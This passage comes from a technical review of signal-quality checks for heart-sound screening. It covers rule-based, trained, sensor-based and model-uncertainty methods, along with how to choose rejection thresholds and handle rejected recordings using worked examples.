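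The same paper found that the public PhysioNet release has no patient identifiers and that its official validation set of 301 recordings also appears in the training set. That part of Tang's data therefore cannot be split by person. Training on three of the four collections and testing on the fourth would need no identifiers and would be closer to what happens when a clinic buys a finished product.

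### Simple threshold rules

Some checks need no training and compare a few numbers with fixed limits. Mubarak, Akram and colleagues (2018) ran a check that combines three such rules before the step that locates the heart sounds. Jamshidi, Arif and colleagues (2024) used the same rules in *Synthetic Time Series Data Generation for Healthcare Applications* to select normal CirCor recordings for training software that generates artificial heart sounds. They began by cutting off the first and last 10% of each recording, where handling noise is common.

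One rule uses the root mean square of successive differences, which measures how far the waveform jumps from one sample to the next:

$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(x_{n+1}-x_n\right)^2}$$

Jamshidi and colleagues reject a recording when this value reaches 0.1. Another rule rejects a recording if the number of times the waveform crosses zero, divided by the number of samples, is above 0.3. The last rule requires a normal number of peaks in at least half of the recording's 2.2-second windows.

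All three limits depend on details that are easy to change by accident. A pure tone crosses zero twice per cycle, so a ratio of 0.3 corresponds to 600 Hz at CirCor's 4,000 samples a second but to 150 Hz at Tang's 1,000. If a developer reduced the sampling rate and kept the limit, the rule would start to reject murmurs. At 4,000 samples a second, filtering the recording to 40–400 Hz first would keep the ratio from rising much above 0.2, and the rule would accept almost anything.

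Whether a recording passes the limit on jumps between samples depends on how it was scaled. At 4,000 samples a second, a clean 100 Hz tone with a standard deviation of 1 has a root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD) of about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.2, as it might have in a recording rescaled to between −1 and 1, its RMSSD is about 0.03. The same sound therefore fails after standardising and passes after rescaling by the peak.

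The expected number of heartbeats per window depends on age. The newborn study gives the usual range as two to four per 2.2 seconds, or 55–109 beats a minute. Many healthy babies' hearts beat faster than that, so the study also tried ranges of four to seven and two to eight. The software must also count heartbeats, not every peak in the waveform. When Tang and colleagues rebuilt the rule for their comparison, the peak count that worked best was 169 per window. That is 77 peaks a second, far too many to be heartbeats but about what a 77 Hz vibration would produce, so their version probably measured the pitch of S1 and S2. This may partly explain why the rules did worst in their comparison.

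Rules are still useful for obvious faults. *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* discards four-second clips that are nearly silent, with a root-mean-square amplitude below 0.001, or that show signs of clipping, with more than 1% of samples within 1% of the maximum. Software must apply the first rule before it rescales the clip by its peak, because rescaling sets at least one of the 8,000 samples to a magnitude of 1. The root-mean-square amplitude is then at least 0.011, so every clip would pass. The clipping rule also works best on the raw file.

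### Methods that need the beats first

If software has located each S1 and S2, it can compute more specific measures of quality. The newborn study describes one feature that compares all the S1s in a recording with one another, and all the S2s. In a good recording every S1 sounds much the same, so a large total difference suggests noise or bad segmentation. Another feature counts the segments that are outliers among those with the same label.

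Features like these can expose a sequence of beats that the segmentation program has marked in pure noise. But because they depend on segmentation, they are unreliable when the recording quality is poor. If the program misses or mislabels a real S1, that sound looks like noise, and the check may reject a recording that a doctor could have used.

Giordano and colleagues reduce this problem by timing the beats with an electrocardiogram, which shows the software where to measure the heart sounds and the noise for their SNR formula. They argue that doctors can understand one number better than a classifier with 187 features, some of which have no clear physical meaning and may change with disease. But most phones and stethoscopes don't record an electrocardiogram, so a screening app would have to go back to segmenting the sound. The calculated SNR can also be too high for very noisy recordings.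 As the team added noise to each recording, the value eventually stopped falling because the software could no longer identify the heart sounds, and they ended the experiment for that recording at that point.

### Comparing a recording with its own cleanest second

Another approach is to find a clean stretch of the recording and compare the rest with it. In *Identification and Removal of Noise in Cardiac Signals*, a master's thesis from the University of Coimbra, Nunes (2016) developed a fast version for home monitoring with two microphones. The software adds the two signals and works in two phases.

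In the first step, the software examines four seconds of the recording at a time and splits them into one-second pieces. It calculates the correlation between every pair of the pieces' spectra. If the average correlation exceeds 0.995, it treats the four seconds as clean. It then picks the one-second stretch within them that has the lowest Teager-Kaiser energy, a measure that rises with both loudness and pitch, and uses that stretch as the reference.

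In the second phase, a one-second window moves through the rest of the recording in steps of 0.2 seconds. The software marks a window as noisy if its spectrum correlates too weakly with the reference or if it has far more high-frequency power than the reference. In an example from the thesis, a window was marked as noisy if the correlation fell below 0.92 or if its power above 170 Hz was more than 6.5 times that of the reference.

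Nunes recorded 23 healthy young people while they closed doors, played music, breathed deeply, swallowed, moved, talked, coughed and laughed on request. Nunes set the software's limits using recordings from six of them and tested it on recordings from the other 17. The software detected 91.2% of the noisy sound and kept 90.9% of the clean sound. It missed 15% of the noise from the body, compared with 5% from the room and 6% from the voice, probably because body noise is quieter and lower in pitch. This is a concern for phones and wearables, which pick up a lot of body noise.

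Nunes also compared a single-microphone version with two published methods. At the mitral position, all three detected about 86% of the noise. The single-microphone version kept 93% of the clean sound, compared with 83% for the method that relies on periodicity and 52% for the one that analyses how the sound's loudness fluctuates.

A personal reference has the big advantage of including the person's own murmur. If the murmur adds power at 300 Hz to every beat, the reference has that extra power too, so the method doesn't count it as noise, as Tang's high-band feature might. Nunes tested this on 12 minutes of recordings from eight heart patients in hospital, and the two-channel version kept 91.7% of the clean sound. This is encouraging but weak evidence about murmurs, because the thesis lists valve disease for only two of the eight patients.

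In the patient recordings, the two-channel version detected 77% of the noise, compared with 84–88% for the single-channel version. The two stethoscopes were held in different hands and rubbed against the skin at different times, so adding their signals diluted the noise from each one. Adding the signals makes sense for noise that reaches both sensors, such as a ringing phone, but friction should be checked separately for each sensor.

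Steady noise could make this method fail completely, because it makes the four pieces more alike. A noisy stretch could then pass as clean and become the reference, and the rest of the recording would match it. The volunteers' recordings alternated between quiet and noisy stretches of 10 or 20 seconds, so the test always included clean sound and did not cover this problem. Slow heart rates are also a problem because, at 50 beats a minute, a beat lasts 1.2 seconds, and some one-second windows would miss S1 or S2 and look different from the reference even without noise.

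Rejecting a one-second window because of a short noise also discards the clean sound on either side of it. Counting those losses reduced the share of clean sound kept in the training data from 93.8% to 85.9%. Nunes then labelled only the middle fifth of each window, which raised that share to 95.7% but cut the share of noise caught from 95.3% to 83.1%.

This method shows which parts of a recording to keep instead of accepting or rejecting the whole, so a single slammed door need not force the person to record again. Nogueira and colleagues similarly choose the most typical segment. They did not test simpler options, such as choosing the segment with the highest estimated SNR or the middle one, so it is unclear how much of their gain over random choice required the grouping.

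### Computing cost

Nunes's method took 0.17 seconds to process a minute of sound on a fast desktop computer, compared with 0.32 and 0.82 seconds for the two competing methods. A phone ten times slower would run Nunes's method in less than two seconds per minute of recording.

Segmentation and some of the entropy features take longer to compute. Tang and colleagues found that the method by Springer's team took more processor time than theirs or the other two they tested, because it has to segment the sound. In the newborn study, on a laptop with ten-second recordings, segmentation took 80 or 120 milliseconds, depending on the program, while the sample entropy of the full autocorrelation took 850 milliseconds. Sample entropy is slow because it compares every stretch of a curve with every other. Ten seconds at 1,000 samples a second involves about 50 million comparisons, while the same curve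 at 30 samples a second, the rate Tang and colleagues use for this step, involves about 45,000.

In the newborn study, dropping the slow features cut the computing time for heart sounds from 1.12 seconds to 130 milliseconds, while accuracy averaged over the five grades went from 56.8% to 56.7%. Adding features beyond about the first five brought little further improvement, much as Tang and colleagues found. Their first five include neither of the entropy measures.

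How fast a check needs to be depends on when the person sees the result. If the result appears after the recording ends, one second is fast enough. Live feedback that helps someone move a stethoscope to a better spot has to be quicker, and the limit in the newborn study is 400 milliseconds. That study did not test phones, which would probably be slower than the laptop. Giordano and colleagues consider most published methods too demanding to run in real time on the small processor inside a sensor. A patch could run the clipping and energy rules and send a phone the recordings that pass. The phone has enough power to calculate the periodicity features.

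## Trained detectors, extra sensors and the diagnostic model's own uncertainty

Formulas that use a single sound channel fail in predictable ways. Mains hum makes a recording look cleaner, footsteps can be mistaken for heartbeats, and a murmur can be counted as noise. A developer can instead train a detector on recordings from the device being used, add a sensor that picks up the interference separately, or use the diagnostic model's own output as a warning.

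### Detectors trained for one device

A check designed for stethoscopes may not suit a bone-conduction sensor, which shuts out most room noise but not movement. Wu and colleagues built a detector for this sensor using 24,581 five-second segments from 750 people. Two annotators labelled each segment good, medium or poor, with medium meaning that there was some noise but the heartbeat was still identifiable. The detector calculates 25 features from each segment. Several, such as kurtosis, also appear in Tang and colleagues' classifier. Others measure whether the gaps between envelope peaks alternate between short and long, a pattern that is less useful at fast heart rates.

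The best of six classifiers used 21 of the features and had an accuracy of 91.4% and an AUROC of 0.967. Even logistic regression, the simplest, reached 88.5%. Removing any one group of features lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The average sensitivity across the three classes was only 85.1%, so the detector did worse on the rarer classes than its accuracy suggests.

These scores probably overstate how well the detector works on people who weren't in its training data. The five-second segments start two seconds apart, so neighbouring segments overlap by three seconds. Wu and colleagues balanced the five test groups by quality class but don't mention keeping each person's segments in the same group. If they assigned segments to groups at random, about 96% of test segments had an immediate neighbour in the training data.

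Detecting movement is easier than grading quality, because movement is often much louder than the heart. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier for LubDubDecoder, their earbud system, to separate ten-second clips with movement from clips without it. Its only input is a compact summary of the spectrum of the earbud's sound. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data after training on the rest, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.994 and an accuracy of 97.7%.

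All the clips came from one member of the team, and results in the same paper show that generalising from one person is risky. Heartbeats recorded at the ear had an average correlation of 0.82 after a person took the earbuds out and put them back, but 0.31 between people and 0.15 between devices. In a one-hour test during everyday activities, the system flagged every period of movement, as well as snoring during a nap, and kept the quiet periods of desk work. That is a good sign, but one hour from one person is too little to establish a false rejection rate.

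### Naming the fault

During surgery, an anaesthetist can monitor the heart through an oesophageal stethoscope, a probe in the patient's gullet. Shin, Seo and colleagues sorted 718 segments from 126 surgical patients into normal and six abnormal types in *A Comprehensive Guide to Signal Quality Assessment Across Diverse Abnormal Types*. An earlier abstract by Shin and colleagues lists five abnormal types: interference from lung sounds, spikes, a missing S1 or S2, murmurs and arrhythmias (irregular heart rhythms).

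Calling all of these types faults would be misleading, because murmurs and arrhythmias are features of the patient's heartbeat. A single quality score could be as low for a murmur as for noisy breathing, and the software would then discard a recording that should lead to an echocardiogram. Naming the type also helps the operator decide what to do. A phone app can prompt for a pause in breathing when it detects lung sounds, or for a new position when S2 is missing. Software can remove a spike without the operator's help.

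The method in the earlier abstract sorted recordings mainly by two measurements, the Gini index and the degree of periodicity. The Gini index measures how unevenly a signal is spread out, from 0 when every sample is equal to nearly 1 when a few samples contain almost everything. If S1 and S2 fill a fifth of each beat evenly, with silence between them, the Gini index of the energy is 0.8. Adding steady noise with the same total power as the heart sounds lowers it to 0.4. A murmur also lowers it by filling the gaps. The degree of periodicity, which Tang and colleagues also use, helped to distinguish arrhythmias and spikes. An arrhythmia can disturb the rhythm while leaving the gaps between sounds quiet, so the two measurements together are more informative than either alone.

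The final version used logistic regression and scored 0.92 on precision (the share of its labels that were right), sensitivity and F1, each averaged over the seven categories. Shin and colleagues tested it on one patient at a time after training on the other 125, so no patient was in both the training and test sets. This makes the result more trustworthy than the bone-conduction one, though the 0.92 comes from far fewer recordings. Anaesthetised patients don't talk, walk or hold the sensor themselves, so a phone app would need a different list of faults.

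### An accelerometer, a second microphone or an electrocardiogram

An accelerometer measures how the device moves. A footstep or a slip of the hand shakes the device far more than a heartbeat does, while sound from a television hardly moves it. Software can therefore reject any second in which acceleration exceeds a limit, without analysing the sound. A murmur barely affects the accelerometer, so this rule is unlikely to reject signs of disease as noise. But it will miss conversation, appliances and any rubbing too slight to shake the device.

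A phone's built-in accelerometer can also help confirm contact with the body. In Zhang and colleagues' placement test, a phone picked up a recognisable heartbeat even on the side of the ribs and at two places on the lower abdomen, so a heartbeat in the accelerometer signal doesn't prove that the phone is in the right position. Subtracting the whole accelerometer signal from the sound is also unsafe, because this could remove part of S1.

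A second microphone facing the room records noise with little or no heart sound. Earlier attempts to subtract that noise struggled because it changes on its way through the chest and the casing. Detecting the noise is easier than removing it. Software can calculate the coherence between the two microphones at each frequency f:

$$C(f) = \frac{|P_{xy}(f)|^2}{P_{xx}(f)\,P_{yy}(f)}$$

P_xx and P_yy are the powers at the chest and room microphones, and P_xy measures how consistently the two signals vary together. If the room microphone records only room noise, the coherence C is the share of the chest recording's power at that frequency that came from the room. A coherence of 0.5 means that room noise has as much power as everything else in the chest recording at, say, 300 Hz, including any murmur. At 0.9, room noise has nine times as much power as the rest, so the SNR is at best about −9.5 dB.

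Simple subtraction fails when the casing weakens some frequencies more than others, but coherence stays the same. The software has to average over many slices of sound because a single slice always gives a coherence of 1, and even ten slices of unrelated sound give about 0.1. Coherence doesn't detect noise that reaches only the chest microphone, such as rubbing or digestive sounds.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows when the heart sounds should occur. S1 follows the QRS complex, the sharp electrical spike at the start of each beat, and S2 follows the T wave, which marks the heart's electrical recovery. In *Bidirectional Fiducial Matching of Electrocardiography and Phonocardiography for Multimodal Signal Quality Assessment*, Proaño-Guevara, Lobo and colleagues use neural networks to find these four events and score how well they line up. The method treats neither the ECG nor the heart-sound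 recording as the reference, since either could be noisy.

The score reached an AUROC of 0.79 on 564 pairs of recordings that annotators had graded bad, uncertain or good, which is modest for a method that needs extra electrodes. Its advantage is that it doesn't require a regular heartbeat. Atrial fibrillation lowers any periodicity score, but each S1 still follows its own QRS complex. The score provides little information about murmurs, because S1 and S2 can line up with the ECG even when noise fills the gaps between them.

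### Adding the wearer's activity

A wearable can also record what the person was doing. *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady, 2026) describes a 2022 student project that trained a neural network to separate clean from noisy ten-second stretches of ECG recordings, not heart sounds. On 1,602 stretches labelled by two cardiologists, the network caught 215 of the 221 noisy ones and wrongly rejected 128 of the 1,381 clean ones.

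The device's accelerometer and barometer also logged posture and activity. The network didn't use this information, but the researchers later compared it with the network's results for one patient over three days. The patient was most often sitting or standing upright during both noisy and clean stretches, and the posture or activity was unknown for many noisy stretches.

Counts like these can't show which activities cause noise. If someone sits for ten hours, one of them noisy, and walks for one hour, half of it noisy, more noise is recorded during sitting, even though recordings made while walking are five times as likely to be noisy. A developer would need to know what share of the time spent on each activity is noisy. A patch could then record at the best times or prompt the wearer to sit down.

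More importantly, when Mao and colleagues ran the network on 10,247 clean ECGs from another database, it accepted 91% of those with a normal rhythm but only 66% of those with atrial fibrillation and 59% of those with supraventricular tachycardia, a type of fast rhythm. The network evidently treated unusual heartbeats as noise. A heart-sound detector that learns "clean" mostly from healthy people could likewise reject murmurs, and its accuracy on a test set of mostly healthy people would barely show the problem.

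### Why a model can be confidently wrong

The diagnostic model already attaches a probability to each answer, so rejecting its least confident answers would seem to need no separate check. A neural network usually calculates these probabilities from raw scores, one for each possible answer, with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the raw score for answer k. If "murmur" scores 3 and "no murmur" scores 0, the probability of a murmur is 95%. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the model cannot assign any probability to "neither", even for a recording of a vacuum cleaner.

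Noise can even raise the diagnostic model's confidence. Suppose a network's murmur score rises with the energy between S1 and S2. A dishwasher may put more energy there than any murmur in the training data did. If the score doubles from 3 to 6, the network's estimated probability of a murmur rises from 95% to 99.8%. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) cites theoretical evidence that this overconfidence is inherent in certain network designs. The researchers improved existing tests for unfamiliar input by adding a measure of extreme values in the network's next-to-last layer, often raising AUROC by ten or more points out of 100.

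A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before applying the formula. With T = 2, the scores of 3 and 0 give 82% instead of 95%. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Cardiac Auscultation for Murmur Detection via Parallel-Attentive Models with Uncertainty Estimation*, applied it to a murmur detector trained on the CirCor collection. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 9.8 to 4.3 percentage points at the patient level.

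Temperature scaling makes the model's stated probabilities better match how often it is right, but it does little for a quality check. When the model chooses between two answers, dividing every score by the same temperature T leaves the recordings in the same order of confidence, so the check would reject the same ones first. The developers also choose T using recordings like those in the training data, so it may be wrong for noisier ones.

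### Asking the model more than once

Another approach is to measure how much the answer varies when the model changes slightly. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step to prevent overfitting. If dropout stays on during use, each run gives a slightly different answer.

De Simone, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for On-the-Edge Murmur Detection*, ran a murmur detector ten times on each two-second segment. Half of their confidence score comes from the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are evenly split. The other half is the agreement between the runs:

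$$C = 1 - 4\,\text{var}(\text{predicted class})$$

Each run of the model outputs 1 for a murmur and 0 for none. If all ten runs agree, the score C is 1. If eight runs output 1 and two output 0, the variance is 0.16 and C is 0.36. An even split gives a C of 0. Discarding answers with a low C raised sensitivity by 3%.

Training several networks and comparing their outputs works similarly. *Beyond Heart Murmur Detection* (Elola, Aramendi and colleagues, 2022) used 15 networks to grade the murmurs of 1,007 patients as absent, soft or loud. The median disagreement was 0.11 for patients graded correctly and 0.15 for those graded incorrectly. Discarding the patients with the most uncertain grades, under 7% of the total, raised the average scores by about two points.

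The disagreement values for correctly and wrongly graded patients overlap a good deal. A cutoff of 0.13 would have removed about 87 of the 116 errors, along with at least 220 correctly graded patients. One case hints that noise may raise disagreement. The networks confused a loud murmur with no murmur in only one patient, whose recordings were noisy and whose disagreement was 0.23. But Elola and colleagues had left out every patient whose recordings the CirCor expert had found too poor to label, so the study didn't test the measure on the recordings that most need rejecting.

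Most systems also cut a recording into windows. Measuring disagreement between the windows takes little extra computation, but the final answer can hide that disagreement. HMS-Net, one of the detectors that Ladislaus and colleagues tested, reports a murmur when the windows it labels as murmur add up to three seconds in any one recording. Without added noise, this rule scored 2.9 points higher than a majority vote on the competition's measure. With spikes in 5% of the samples, the gap grew to 16.8 points, which the researchers attribute to disagreement between windows. A developer should therefore keep the results for each window. Comparing windows from the same chest position is better, since a real murmur may be audible at only one of the four positions.

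Software that divides the sound into heartbeats can also warn of poor signal quality. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm* (McDonald, Gales and Agarwal, 2024) describes a winning entry in the 2022 PhysioNet competition that segments the sound and detects murmurs in one step. The algorithm fits four models of the heartbeat sequence in parallel and compares the confidence of the fits to detect murmurs and estimate signal quality.

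### What happened with pulse signals

No published heart-sound study appears to have added noise in controlled steps and recorded how the model's confidence changed. The closest evidence comes from optical pulse sensors like those in smartwatches. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on 260,000 simulated 25-second signals. One was a neural network that received the pulse waveform, and the other received calculated rhythm features and a signal quality score.

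The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to set a cutoff. The answers that pass the cutoff should include the right one at least 90% of the time, a target the researchers chose. A result is uncertain if both possible answers pass or neither does. The 90% guarantee holds only if new signals resemble the examples, and signals with artefacts do not.

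The worst artefact was a 12-second displacement of the sensor. The waveform network's sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.40, yet conformal prediction marked only 6% of its results as uncertain. Its specificity was 0.83 and half the signals contained atrial fibrillation, so at least 32% of all its results were wrong but not marked as uncertain. The feature-based detector's sensitivity fell less, to 0.63, and 34% of its results were marked as uncertain. Depending on the artefact, discarding uncertain results removed 36–64% of the feature-based detector's false alarms and 6–12% of the waveform network's.

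The second detector's inputs include a quality score, which may explain part of the difference. Sološenko and colleagues suggest that this score made the detector's errors rise gradually as artefacts got longer. This is a reason to give a heart-sound diagnostic model a quality measurement as an input. The results also depend on the choice of 90%. At 95%, on clean signals, the waveform network marked 27% of its results as uncertain and the feature-based detector only 2%, the reverse of the pattern with artefacts at 90%. Developers should therefore test the warning on noisy recordings at the setting they plan to use.

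### Testing for unfamiliar input

Instead of asking how sure the model is, software can ask whether the recording resembles the training data. One test uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2 = (v-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu)$$

Here v is the list of values that the network computes internally for the recording, μ is the average of those values in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. A deviation from the average adds more to the distance if that value varied little in training. For example, a difference of 0.5 is ordinary for a value with a standard deviation of 1 but extreme for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

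*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports such tests on a network for lung sounds. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar recordings, the Mahalanobis test rejected 98% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of everyday sounds, but only 46% of lung recordings from a different stethoscope. A simpler test that combines the network's raw scores into one number did little better than chance on either set (AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61).

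Tests for unfamiliar recordings work well for catching gross errors, such as a phone left on a table, recording a television. They are a poor substitute for a quality check because they can flag usable recordings, such as a clean one from a new stethoscope or one with a rare murmur. They would also pass a recording with rubbing noise if the training data contained many like it.

### Choosing between the routes

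| Route | Data needed | Computing cost | On a new device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained quality detector | Thousands of graded segments, ideally from many people and including disease | Low with calculated features, higher with a neural network | Needs testing and probably retraining |
| Extra sensor | Few graded recordings, enough to set limits | Very low for an accelerometer, higher for matching an ECG | The principle carries over, but the limits need resetting and the device must have the sensor |
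| Diagnostic model's uncertainty | No quality grades, but recordings with known diagnoses to set a cutoff | 10–30 times the model's own cost with dropout, almost nothing for window agreement | May stay confident while accuracy falls |
| Unfamiliar-input test | The diagnostic model's training recordings | One run of the model and a short calculation | May reject clean recordings because the device is new |

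Dropout can be too slow for a small device. De Simone and colleagues cite a murmur detector that takes 120 milliseconds per segment on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. A 20-second recording cut into two-second segments that start every second has 19 segments, which would take about 2.3 seconds with one run per segment and 23 seconds with ten. A smaller model reduces the computation. The lightest network that De Simone's team tested was about as accurate as the heaviest, with about 23,000 adjustable values instead of 2.3 million.

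For a phone app, the accelerometer is the obvious first check, since it costs nothing and can be used before any heart-sound data have been collected. A trained detector is then needed to catch room noise and weak contact. The diagnostic model's uncertainty works best as a last check, because it can catch recordings that are clean but hard to classify, and it is least reliable on noisy recordings, which the earlier checks should have removed.

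Adjusting the sound from a new device may avoid some retraining. Zhang and colleagues compared the average spectrum of ten heartbeats on each new earphone or headphone with the same person's spectrum on a reference device, and corrected later recordings by the ratio. The corrected waveforms had an average correlation of 0.94 with the reference device's, across three people and four devices. If the reference came from someone else, the correction would include differences between the two people's hearts and could weaken a murmur. Playing the same test sound into both devices would avoid that problem.

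## Choosing the rejection threshold and dealing with rejected recordings

Most quality checks produce a score, and a developer has to choose the score below which the software rejects a recording. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad recordings through but leaves more people without a result. The check's usefulness depends largely on what happens to those people.

### Coverage against error

Two numbers describe the effect of a threshold:

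$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted recordings}}{\text{all recordings}} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers on accepted recordings}}{\text{accepted recordings}}$$

These are the standard definitions, as given in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026). Risk falls as coverage falls if the quality score is useful, but would stay the same if the software rejected recordings at random. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a curve that plots risk against coverage. The area under the curve summarises all thresholds, but a clinic uses only one, and the check with the better area may perform worse at that threshold.

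A developer can fix either the error rate or the coverage, which is the share of recordings accepted, and let the other follow. *COVER* (2026), a study of software that labels stages of sleep, fixes a tolerable error rate, accepts as many results as possible within it and leaves the rest for a later step. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes fixing the coverage and finding the threshold that gives it. To accept 85% of 200 trial recordings, the developer sorts them by score and rejects the lowest 30. The trial recordings should come from the place where people will use the device, because a threshold that rejects 15% of recordings elsewhere may reject far more in an emergency room.

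The dog app in *Instant Preliminary Cardiac Analysis from Smartphone Auscultation* shows a heart rate only if the recording scores at least 70 for quality. This threshold kept 32 of 38 one-minute recordings. Before filtering, 90% of recordings had a heart-rate accuracy of at least 78.9%, and after filtering, 90% of those kept had an accuracy of at least 86.3%. For clips of 30–40 seconds, the app rejected a similar share, but the accuracy reached by 90% of recordings rose only from 74.0% to 76.5%. The gain for one-minute recordings depends on six rejected recordings, so it is a rough guide at best.

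Overall error is a poor measure of risk in screening. Disease is rare, so software that labels everyone "normal" is seldom wrong. Developers should therefore plot missed disease and false alarms separately.

Leaving out difficult recordings can raise reported sensitivity a great deal. In the 2022 manual for its murmur software, the digital stethoscope maker Eko reported a sensitivity of 88% when a panel of cardiologists agreed there was a murmur, but 25% when the panel could not agree and another cardiologist had to decide. For a newer version, a summary from the US regulator, the FDA (2025), gives a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 86.0% after excluding 259 of the 2,460 recordings because cardiologists could not agree on them. If half of those 259 contained a murmur and the new version detected 25% of them, its overall sensitivity would be about 77%. Cardiologists may disagree because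 a murmur is faint rather than because the recording is noisy, but excluding the recording has the same effect on reported sensitivity.

### An invented example of 1,000 people

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people have their hearts recorded and 50 of them have valve disease. Of the recordings, 400 are noisy, including 20 from people with the disease. The software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% on clean recordings and 60% on noisy ones.

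With no quality check, the software finds 27 of the 30 diseased people with clean recordings and 12 of the 20 with noisy ones. It also flags 57 healthy people with clean recordings and 152 with noisy ones. The table compares this with four ways of handling the noisy recordings. In the last three, a second recording is clean for half of the 400 people whose first was noisy.

| Noisy recordings | Disease found, of 50 | Referrals | People left without an answer |
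|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 39 | 248 | 0 |
| Reject, and nothing follows | 27 | 84 | 400 |
| Record again, then drop the failures | 36 | 112 | 200 |
| Record again, then use the noisy answer for the failures | 42 | 194 | 0 |
| Record again, then refer the failures | 46 | 312 | 0 |

If the software rejects noisy recordings and no one follows up on them, its sensitivity is 90% among people whose recordings it accepts, compared with 78% without a noise check. But it finds 27 people with disease instead of 39. A study that reported only the accepted recordings would make this look like an improvement.

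Dropping anyone whose second recording also fails the noise check still finds fewer people than having no check. To match the 39 found without a check, second attempts would have to succeed for two-thirds of the people whose first recording was rejected. Using the result from a noisy recording as a last resort finds three more people than no check, with 54 fewer referrals.

Screening results from noisy recordings carry little information. Before the test, each person has a 5% chance of disease. A "refer" result from a noisy recording raises it to 7%, and a "do not refer" result lowers it to 3.4%. With a clean recording, the same results change it to 32% and 0.6%. Referring everyone whose second attempt fails therefore finds four more people with disease than using the noisy results, but takes 118 more echocardiograms. That is about 30 per extra person found, which is worthwhile only if missing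 a case is at least as bad as doing 30 echocardiograms.

### How costs move the threshold

Chow's rule, the classic rule for rejection, withholds an answer when the expected cost of giving one is too high. In this example, the alternative to accepting a recording is to repeat it and refer the person if the repeat fails. Let M be the cost of a missed case, E the cost of an echocardiogram and R the cost of a repeat. If s is both the sensitivity and the specificity at a given level of quality, and 5% of people have disease, accepting a recording costs on average:

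$$C_{\text{accept}}(s) = 0.05(1-s)M + \left[0.05s + 0.95(1-s)\right]E$$

The first term is the cost of missed disease, and the second is the cost of referrals. Rejecting the recording costs:

$$C_{\text{reject}} = R + g\,C_{\text{accept}}(0.9) + (1-g)E$$

Here g is the share of repeat recordings that succeed. The software should reject a recording when accepting it costs more than rejecting it. The formulas assume that an echocardiogram never misses disease.

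Take the echocardiogram as the unit of cost, and suppose that a repeat costs 0.05 and a missed case 50. Accepting a noisy recording then costs 1.41 on average, accepting a clean one 0.39 and rejecting either 0.745. The two choices cost the same when s is 80%, so the software should reject any recording on which its sensitivity and specificity would be lower. Changing one assumption at a time moves this limit:

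| Assumption | Reject if sensitivity and specificity would be below |
|---|---|
| Starting values, with half of repeats successful | 80% |
| A missed case costs 100 instead of 50 | 86% |
| A repeat costs 0.25 instead of 0.05 | 74% |
| An echocardiogram costs 2 instead of 1 | 72% |
| A quarter of repeats succeed instead of half | 75% |

A more expensive echocardiogram lowers the limit because half of the rejected people end up having one. If the programme instead used the result from the noisy recording after a failed repeat, the starting limit would be 87%, and doubling the price of an echocardiogram would raise it to 88%. A developer therefore can't set the threshold before deciding what happens to rejected people.

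To turn the limit into a quality score, the developer has to measure sensitivity and specificity against echocardiography at each level of quality. This takes a large study. If 1,000 people include 50 with disease and the developer sorts them into five quality bands, each band has about ten people with disease, and one more missed case lowers that band's sensitivity by about ten percentage points.

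### What to reject

A check can reject a heartbeat, a few seconds of sound, a whole recording or one chest position. Rejecting small pieces saves more of the sound, but the software must check that enough remains. The murmur detector in *Multiple instance learning framework can facilitate explainability in murmur detection* trains on the best-quality segment of each recording and discards recordings with fewer than three usable heartbeats. Most clinicians in Shariat Panah's survey wanted at least six.

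Marocchi and colleagues reject short stretches of a recording. Their software divides the recording into frames of fixed length, computes each frame's energy as the sum of its squared samples, and marks any frame whose energy exceeds a set multiple of the median. This catches a knock or a jolt but misses steady noise, which raises the median too. When the team joined a person's separate recordings end to end, they also discarded the sound around each join, since an abrupt join can look like a click.

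In the invented example, if software could cut the noise out of half of the 400 noisy recordings and leave enough heartbeats, 200 people would have usable recordings without a second attempt, with almost no extra work. This works for coughs and slips of the hand. For steady noise or weak contact, it is better to reject the whole recording and ask for another.

Rejecting recordings by position means deciding how many usable positions a person needs. If each position had an independent 20% chance of being unusable, 41% of people would have all four usable, while almost everyone would have at least one. The network built by Nogueira and colleagues needs all four. Even before considering noise, they had to leave out 833 of the 1,568 people in the CirCor collection because at least one position had no recording.

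Software can refer someone based on a murmur at one position, but a clean recording from one position isn't enough to clear them. Eko's manual tells users to analyse all the listening positions before making a referral decision.

HMS-Net, which Ladislaus and colleagues rebuilt, also reports a murmur if it detects one in any recording. If it detects none, it outputs "unknown" when at least one recording is unclear and fewer than two are murmur-free. Someone with two murmur-free recordings and two unclear ones therefore counts as having no murmur. Compared with a majority vote on the original recordings, this rule identified 31 percentage points more of the people with murmurs, but 19 points fewer of the people whose recordings the expert had found too poor to judge. The 19-point figure is uncertain because that group had only 68 people.

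### Recording again

*Diagnostic performance of coronary artery disease prediction model (CAD-score system)* describes a palm-sized recorder with a stick-on sensor, used to listen for signs of narrowed coronary arteries. If the sound is poor, the device immediately prompts the user to record again while the person is still there.

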